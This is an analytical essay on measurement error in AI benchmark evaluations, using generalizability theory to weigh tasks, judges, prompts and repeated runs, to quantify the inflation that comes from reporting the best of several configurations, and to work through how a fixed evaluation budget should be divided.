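Both problems in the invented example are common here. Five benchmarks in six gave no error bar or statistical test, so readers couldn't see even the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For the 93% that did not rely purely on random selection, no formula can extend the score to a wider class of tasks without an extra assumption. Reporting may have improved since. Nearly half of the more recent papers in Anand's audit gave some measure of uncertainty, but those papers compare systems, and most don't introduce benchmarks.

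Taking questions from a convenient source can hold a facet fixed without anyone deciding to. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that benchmark designers often reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with larger numbers, and a score on AIME questions would not predict how well they solve problems that contain them. The size of the numbers would contribute almost nothing to an error bar calculated from a thousand AIME questions.

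One check is to compare results from benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning, which has several benchmarks, including MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a comparison to other benchmarks of similar abilities.

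Two evaluations can correlate across many systems and still disagree about how two of those systems compare. In an invented example, two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks. A company then gives both models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, and one model scores 17 points higher.

Two systems can tie on a good index and still differ widely on work tasks. Suppose scores on the work tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the index. If the scores are normally distributed, two systems that tie on the index will differ by 17 points or more on the work tasks about 18% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, that falls to about 1%. An index can therefore be a good guide to which systems are strong but a poor basis for claiming that two particular systems are equally useful.

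Treating the results on the work tasks as conclusive would be a similar mistake. The tasks come from one company, and the grades reflect that company's idea of good work. The 17-point lead would be good evidence about which model would serve that company better, but weaker evidence about which would serve a law firm or a hospital better. A lead can also justify the claim that one model is better at this work without showing that it can do the work, because both models may fall below the standard the company expects of its employees.

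### Reporting the best of several tests

So far the evaluator has picked one configuration without knowing which way it would push the result. Often, though, a developer can try several prompts, judges or versions of a model and publish the most flattering one. The unmeasured variance then becomes a gain. If K configurations have the same true score and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best one is too high on average by

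inflation = E[max of K] × σ

where E[max of K] is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

Messing simulated the effect of reporting only the best of several configurations, using variance components from ratings of political ideology on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points with no real improvement. The expected maximum of ten standard normal draws is 1.54, so σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each score, must be about 0.17. Multiplying σ by the expected maximum for any other number of attempts gives the inflation for that number.

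| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.42 |

Most of the damage comes early. The second attempt adds about 0.10 points, while going from 27 attempts to 100 adds 0.08.

The row for 27 matches the number of private Llama 4 versions that Singh and colleagues found Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena. Messing says the inflation is roughly 40% higher at 27 attempts than at ten, but the formula gives about 30%. The 0.34 points would not apply to Chatbot Arena, because people vote there on a different scale.

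Meta's versions were also different models, so some of the winner's lead was probably real. If the true quality of the versions varies with variance τ² and each measurement has error variance ε², then on average the real share of the winner's lead over the other versions is

τ²/(τ² + ε²)

which is the generalizability coefficient for that set of versions. If both standard deviations are 10 rating points, the best of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version, and 14 of those points will vanish on a second measurement. Developers tend to compare versions that are nearly the same, which makes τ² small and most of the lead illusory.

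Messing reports other advantages that Singh and colleagues described. Providers could withdraw the scores of versions that did badly, and proprietary models received 61.4% of all the comparison data. Using data from Chatbot Arena raised performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%, with no matching gain on outside benchmarks. Because this gain isn't due to chance, repeated tests on the same kind of prompt would confirm it, and only a different kind of task would show how narrow it is.

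Averaging over several configurations reduces how much a developer can inflate a score by searching for a favorable configuration. In Messing's simulation with ten attempts, using eight prompt wordings instead of one cut the inflation by only 12%. Using three judges instead of one cut it by 30%, and three judges with five wordings cut it by 46%, to about 0.14 points. Judges matter more here because differences in their average ratings make up 73% of the variance that a developer can exploit. Tripling the judges removes two thirds of that 73%, or about half of the exploitable variance. The inflation falls by less than half because it depends on the standard deviation, which falls by a little under 30%.

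These percentages apply when the developer can choose the judge, as in internal tests and most tests in research papers. On a leaderboard with a fixed judge, a developer can still search over prompts, settings and model versions, but not over judges, the largest source of variation in this simulation.

A search made in good faith can also have this effect. On the 50 responses about state institutions, Messing's 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, with a range from 66% to 84%. Part of the best combination's 84% is probably luck with those responses, because an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of 6 points when measured on 50 responses. A researcher who adopted that combination and reported that the method is 84% accurate would therefore probably be overstating its accuracy. Testing the combination on new responses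 would show by how much.

Messing also cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who studied social-science research that uses language models to label texts. Their study covered 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypothesis tests. Varying the model, prompt and similar settings led to the wrong conclusion in 31% of the tests. Someone who deliberately searched the settings could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

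### Can hand-picked tasks stand for a larger set?

The most serious objection to this theory is that its central assumption, that tasks, prompts and judges are random samples from a universe, is false. In practice, evaluators collect tasks that are easy to score, write a few prompts and use whichever judges they can afford. Nobody has a list of all coding tasks or all acceptable judges to draw from. On this view, a variance component for judges describes a population that does not exist, and the interval based on it is no more meaningful than the narrow one it replaces.

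Defenders of the theory usually answer that conditions need only be exchangeable, not randomly selected. Conditions are exchangeable if the evaluator would have been just as willing to use any other set of the same size from the universe, and has no reason to expect the chosen ones to differ systematically from the rest. Messing's model assumes that prompt wordings are exchangeable. When Messing simulated a violation of this assumption, using wordings whose variances differed by up to a factor of eight, the predicted errors were off by no more than 2%.

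That is reassuring about wordings of unequal variability, but it doesn't help if a whole kind of wording is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 generated Messing's wordings by paraphrasing one instruction, so Messing treats the estimated effect of wording as a lower limit. The problem is worse for tasks. Suppose 70% of an office's jobs are short and 30% are long, and a system succeeds on 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. Its universe score is 78%. An evaluator who tests 1,000 short jobs and no long ones will report about 90%, with a margin of ±2 points, and no analysis of those results will reveal the 12-point overestimate. METR's time horizons have this problem, since few tasks in the suite are long enough to challenge the newest systems. Messing makes the same point about a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would give precise results but cover only part of the subject.

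Another answer is to treat the facet, such as judges or tasks, as fixed and make a narrower claim. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* defends this option and notes that ignoring the variation between stimuli is not always an error and that the right approach is sometimes debatable. The claim "A beats B according to this judge, on these 500 tasks" doesn't depend on a hypothetical population of judges or tasks, and a careful evaluator can prove it.

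Hardly anyone wants to know only how a system did on 500 particular tasks with one judge. A company buys a system for next year's work, which won't consist of those tasks. If the evaluator declines to generalize, the buyer has to do it, with less information about how the tasks and the judge were chosen. A narrow claim is still better than an unsupported broad one, particularly if the evaluator lists what stayed fixed, but someone still has to infer from the test how the system will perform in use.

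Evaluators can broaden the evidence by picking judges that differ as much as possible in developer, size and style, instead of relying on a few similar ones, and by varying tasks and prompts in the same way. A result from an unrepresentative sample generalizes well if it is nearly the same under all conditions, and evaluators can test this by choosing conditions where it might differ. If A beats B on short and long jobs, with a strict judge and a lenient one, and in two unrelated harnesses, a reader has some reason to expect the same in a third harness. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 55.2% of benchmarks included at least some tasks chosen to cover a defined range, far more than included any chosen at random.

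A deliberately varied sample gives a poor estimate of variance, however. If judges' preferences for A have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the evaluator picks one judge 0.2 above the average and one 0.2 below, the estimated variance is 0.08 instead of the true 0.01, which would make the error bar for the judges almost three times too wide. Such a sample also doesn't give the right average for ordinary use, in which extreme cases are rare. The evaluator would have to weight the results by how common each kind of task is, which requires usage data. Finally, evaluators can deliberately vary only the features they have thought of.

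Bear and Phillips are therefore right that adding random effects to a model does not by itself justify a general claim. But their objection doesn't support the usual alternative of ignoring judges when calculating the error bar. That approach also rests on an assumption, that judges' preferences don't differ at all, which the studies of AI judges contradict. An interval based on six imperfectly chosen judges is likely to be more accurate, provided readers understand that it covers only judges like those six.

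### When the fixed test is the right target

For some decisions the tasks in the test really are all the tasks that matter. An insurance company may have 250 standard letters and want a system that drafts them correctly. If it tests all 250, there is no larger set to generalize to, and the only remaining error comes from runs and scoring. If it tests n letters out of a total of N, chosen at random, the error variance from the choice of letters shrinks by a factor of

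1 − n/N

With 200 of the 250 letters, that factor is 0.2. If a system handles a given letter the same way every time and gets 70% of them right, the margin falls from ±6.4 points to ±2.8. The usual formulas assume that N is unlimited, so they give too wide a margin here.

A developer who runs the same 300 tests as a release check before every update wants to know whether something that worked last week has stopped working. Keeping the tasks, judge and harness fixed avoids the noise that new tasks would add to that comparison. The fixed test is right for this purpose, but it gives no assurance about anything outside the 300 tests.

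To show that a system can do something at all, such as write working malware, an evaluator needs only one verified success, even if it took an unusual prompt. Trying a hundred prompts and reporting the best result is then a sound method, because the claim is about the best case. The evaluator still has to check that the success wasn't a scoring error, since the best of a hundred noisy scores will look impressive even if the system never succeeded. A failure is much weaker evidence. A system that fails with one prompt, in one harness, on one date may succeed under other conditions, so concluding that it cannot do the task overgeneralizes from a narrow test as much as any claim of superiority does.

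## How should a fixed budget be divided among tasks, judges and runs?

An evaluator who wants a result to hold for other tasks, judges and dates must divide the budget among several of each. A D study predicts the error of any planned design, so once each task, run and judgment has a price, the evaluator can compare the predicted errors of designs that cost the same.

### The procedure

1. State the decision and the universe. An example is choosing between two coding agents for new jobs of the same kind, as any current judge would score them. Rankings depend on the relative error and pass marks on the absolute error.
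2. List the facets that could change the result. Stanford AIMS Lab advises keeping a term in the model if it changes the conclusion, such as the ranking, and not merely because it is statistically significant.
3. Run a small crossed pilot, in which several systems attempt every task and several judges score every answer. Have the systems answer each pilot task at least twice, to separate luck from lasting strengths.
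4. Estimate the variance components.
5. Project the error of a range of possible designs.
6. Price each design, including the cost of writing and checking tasks.
7. Choose the cheapest design that meets the target, or the most precise one the budget allows.
8. Report the universe, the pilot's size, the components, the prices and everything that stayed fixed.

Step 6 was once controversial. A 1973 method by Woodward and Joe maximized the coefficient for a fixed total number of observations. *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (1989) objected that investigators face other constraints, because adding a condition to one facet can cost more than adding one to another. Marcoulides and Goldstein, in *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints*, gave a budget-limited method for crossed designs with two or three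 facets. The objection applies strongly to AI evaluation, where a judgment may cost less than a cent and a coding task with dependable tests may take an engineer a day.

### When repeated runs are worth the money

For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, a score from n tasks with R attempts at each has an error variance of (B + W/R)/n, where B is again the variance between tasks and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. If new tasks cost nothing and the budget pays for C attempts, then n is C/R and the error variance becomes

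(RB + W)/C

This rises with R, so one attempt per task is best, just as one rating per translation was best in Riley and colleagues' study. Repeats and new tasks average out luck equally well, but only new tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

The answer changes if each new task costs c_t and each attempt costs c_r. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of attempts per task:

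R* = √[(W/B) × (c_t/c_r)]

They estimated W and B by running 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for 80% of the problems, so W was only about 0.28 times B. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by just 14%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repeats become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. The practical threshold is higher because the number of attempts must be a whole number. Two attempts per problem are better than one only when a new problem costs more than 2B/W, or about seven, times as much as an attempt.

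These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and W would probably be larger at a higher temperature. They also describe the score of a single system. When two systems are compared on the same problems, shared difficulty cancels out and the smaller interaction σ²(st) replaces B. If shared difficulty makes up three quarters of B, two attempts are better than one once a new problem costs about twice as much as running both systems on it.

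This explains most of the conflict over repeated runs. The advice from Wang and from Bjarnason and colleagues to average many runs applies to benchmarks with a fixed number of tasks. An evaluator who has used all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified can repeat them or pay someone to write more. Anand found that scoring each answer once was best at every budget examined, but that study repeated only the judging of saved answers. Each system answered each task once, so the study didn't measure the value of having systems answer again.

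When the claim is only about a fixed benchmark, evaluators can save money by repeating some tasks more than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that keeps sampling where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise. In an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each, it removed 57% to 97% of the attempts without changing the overall conclusions. This comparison favors the method, because ten attempts at every task is a wasteful plan. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) kept the number of attempts at 1,100 per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its method also uses disagreement between attempts at the same task to calculate the interval, and its intervals were a median of 31% narrower than those from the uniform baseline. Neither method reduces the error in a claim about other tasks.

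*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also divides judge calls unevenly, but does so to keep the largest error on any single response small. That suits filtering individual responses better than comparing averages.

The rule of one attempt per task also assumes that the result is a plain average. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a statistic for which part of the noise is inversely proportional to the square of the number of repeats. For such a statistic, repeating each task can be best even when new tasks are free. Similarly, extra ratings per item helped Homan and colleagues measure absolute distances.

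### Dividing judgments between tasks and judges

Anand's budget counts judgments per system and gives them all the same price. With n_t tasks and n_j judges scoring once, the budget fixes n_t × n_j, and with it the error from the three-way interaction and scoring noise. The evaluator can only trade σ²(st)/n_t against σ²(sj)/n_j, and their sum is smallest when

n_t/n_j = σ²(st)/σ²(sj)

For MT-Bench with all nine judges, the components are 0.286 and about 0.029, which gives roughly ten tasks per judge. At the same price, adding a new judge is always better than having an existing judge score again, because a second scoring reduces only the scoring noise.

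Anand's optima follow this ratio. The minimum detectable differences below come from the rounded components, on the scale from 0 to 5.

| Judgments per system | Best division | Minimum detectable difference | With one judge and as many tasks as judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 tasks, 4 judges | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 360 | 60 tasks, 6 judges | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 1,080 | 108 tasks, 10 judges | 0.21 | 0.48 |

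An evaluator with one judge gains almost nothing from a budget nine times as large. The last row is partly hypothetical because MT-Bench has only 80 tasks and the study had only nine judges.

The best split also depends on the universe of judges. For the six current judges, the single-judge ceiling of 0.798 implies a σ²(sj) of about 0.011 if the other components stay the same. The best use of 120 judgments would then be about 60 tasks and two judges. Anand's prices leave out the cost of producing the answers. If an answer costs much more than a judgment, having more judges score each answer makes sense.

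### Messing's safety and MMLU tests

Messing projected the error of 360 designs for the AILuminate safety ratings. The baseline was the usual practice of scoring each of the 141 responses once, with one judge and one wording of the instructions. Using fewer responses and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Keeping all 141 responses and using three judges and three wordings reduced it by 49%, at nine times the baseline cost. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight repeats, reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

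Most of the 49% reduction comes from adding judges. Messing's published shares imply that three judges with one wording would cut the standard error by roughly 40% at three times the cost, while three wordings with one judge would cut it by about 20%. The full design adds little more because about 80% of its remaining variance comes from having only three judges and 141 responses, which rewording or rescoring cannot reduce. These figures apply to an overall safe rate, not to a ranking of systems.

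Messing's MMLU test compared three ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. The first used each question three times with one wording. The second used as many questions as possible, once each. The third started with a pilot of 30 questions and used a D study to decide what to add at each step. It added the other 170 questions first, then more wordings. At every budget, the first approach had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the third. The second did well until it had used all 200 questions. Its error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets it was about twice that of the third.

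That halving depends on the target, which was evidently accuracy on the 200 questions in the pool. Once a design includes all 200, the choice of questions adds no error, and wording is one of the few remaining sources of error. For a claim about MMLU as a whole, the evaluator could keep adding questions from the remaining 14,000 or so, and extra wordings would be a poor use of the budget until many of those had been added.

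How much averaging helps also depends on the scoring method. On 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, Messing replaced one judge and one wording with three judges and five wordings, for 15 combinations instead of one. Agreement with the human vote rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers separately, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly.

### A worked example with expensive tasks

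Suppose a company has $20,000 to compare two agents that write research reports, which AI judges score from 0 to 100. Writing and checking a new task costs $300. Each attempt by an agent costs $20, and each judgment costs $1. With both agents attempting every task, the total cost is

n_t × [300 + n_r × (40 + 2n_j)]

where n_r is the number of attempts each agent makes at a task. A pilot gives these invented but plausible components: 100 for the interaction between agent and task, 300 for luck in each attempt, 4 for judges favouring particular agents, and 60 for judges' disagreement about single reports. The relative error variance is

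100/n_t + 300/(n_t × n_r) + 4/n_j + 60/(n_t × n_r × n_j)

| Design | Tasks | Attempts per task | Judges | Cost | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 58 | 1 | 1 | $19,836 | 9.6 points |
| Many repeats | 39 | 5 | 1 | $19,890 | 8.0 points |
| Mixed | 45 | 3 | 3 | $19,710 | 6.7 points |

The design with the most tasks does worst, because chance strongly affects the result of a single attempt and a new task costs far more than another attempt. The mixed design does best because it also reduces the error from judges' preferences, which can be averaged out at little cost by adding judges. Adding two more judges and dropping one task would lower the threshold to 6.5 points. Using four attempts per task instead of three, with 41 tasks, would lower it to 6.6, so the exact number of attempts makes little difference.

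The best design can change with the universe the result must generalize to. If the result only has to hold for the judges used, their preferences no longer count as error, and the thresholds become 7.8, 5.8 and 5.9 points. The design with many repeats is then slightly better than the mixed one.

Prices matter as much. If the company already had a large stock of suitable tasks, $20,000 would pay for 434 tasks with one attempt and three judges, giving a threshold of 4.2 points, or 144 tasks with three attempts and three judges, giving a threshold of 4.6 points. Single attempts would again be better. All of these designs use one date and one harness, and the formula leaves out any error from the choice of date or harness.

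### How far to trust a small pilot

A pilot study is more reliable for choosing a design than for predicting its error. Messing tested this on a finished study of political ideology judgments, using 30 of its 150 responses and three of its five wordings to predict the full study's error variance. The prediction was within 5.8% for pairwise choices but 25.5% too low for ratings, which would make confidence intervals about 14% too narrow. In both cases, the subset still showed the main sources of error. Collecting only the subset would have cost $16, compared with $75 for the full study. But the subset came from the same data and used the same three judges, so the test doesn't show whether a pilot with other judges would have led to the same design.

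A rough estimate is often enough because the error changes little near the best design. With 120 MT-Bench judgments, using 60 tasks and two judges instead of 30 tasks and four raises the minimum detectable difference by only 6%. In Messing's simulations, small pilots did little better than chance at choosing between more wordings and more repeats when the two were almost equally useful, but a wrong choice makes little difference then.

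Omitting a facet from the pilot is a more serious mistake. Messing's quick-start guide suggests 30 items, three wordings and five repeats with a single judge, which takes about 450 calls. That pilot cannot measure differences between judges, the largest source of error in Messing's safety study. Thirty items with three wordings, three judges and two repeats would take 540 calls and cover all of these facets.

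A pilot should also include more systems than the two the evaluator wants to compare, because an estimate of σ²(sj) from only two systems can be very imprecise. Suppose the pilot has unlimited tasks and judges' preferences are normally distributed. With two systems and three judges, the 95% interval for σ²(sj) runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. With ten systems and four judges, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate. *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015), which covers studies of classrooms and similar settings, criticizes G studies for rarely reporting such intervals, because readers then cannot tell how well supported the recommendations are.

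Two or three runs per task give a first estimate of W and B. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the most that repeated runs could reduce the variance, then checked the result on the other half. The typical model's variance could fall by at most a factor of 1.34, and the estimates of this factor were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Most of that error came from having only about 50 problems in each half, so more runs would not have reduced it much.

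Estimates from one kind of model can give wrong predictions for another. Messing simulated a noisy, cheaper model and a steadier frontier model, and used each one's components to plan an evaluation of the other. The predicted error was off by 55% to 154%, but the recommended improvement was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time.

### Choosing tasks that separate systems

An evaluator can reduce error by adding tasks and judges, and can also try to increase the variance between systems by selecting tasks on which the systems differ. Anand started with 71 candidate tasks designed to expose differences, such as requests with a false premise or several conflicting constraints. Five systems answered them, and a judge that took no part in the main study scored each answer twice. Anand used 30 of the 38 tasks on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0.

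The variance between systems was 0.456 on the selected tasks, ten times the variance on MT-Bench. With 30 tasks and one judge, the generalizability coefficient was 0.70, above MT-Bench's single-judge maximum of 0.60. Screening the tasks took about 720 judgments, a small number for such a gain.

The gain seems to extend beyond the screening judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The share of variance due to systems was 3.2 times as large as on MT-Bench with OpenAI's judges and 3.8 times as large with Anthropic's. Larger interactions offset part of the gain, because tasks that separate systems also tend to put them in different orders, and σ²(st) rose from 0.286 to 0.474. Arena-Hard, which Anand did not screen, still had a slightly higher single-judge ceiling.

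Screening tasks for large differences changes what the score represents. Suppose A is 0.2 points better than B on 80 of a company's 100 tasks, B is two points better on five, and they tie on the other 15. Over all the tasks, A leads by 0.06 points. An evaluator who screens the tasks will keep only the five and report that B leads by two points. That result would be highly repeatable but wrong about the company's work. Anand therefore describes the selected set as a measuring instrument that does not represent any distribution of tasks.

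One compromise is to screen tasks within each kind and weight the kinds by how often they occur in use. This keeps every kind of task in the test, though the tasks selected within each kind may still be unusual. Another compromise is to use screened tasks to detect changes between versions of a system, and a random sample of real tasks to decide which system to buy.

The systems used for screening should resemble the ones the evaluation will compare. Anand's selected tasks barely separated frontier models, and tasks chosen because old models fail them may be easy for all the new ones. Screening on a single set of answers also favours tasks on which one system did well by chance. The evaluator should therefore collect new answers for the comparison and exclude the screening scores.
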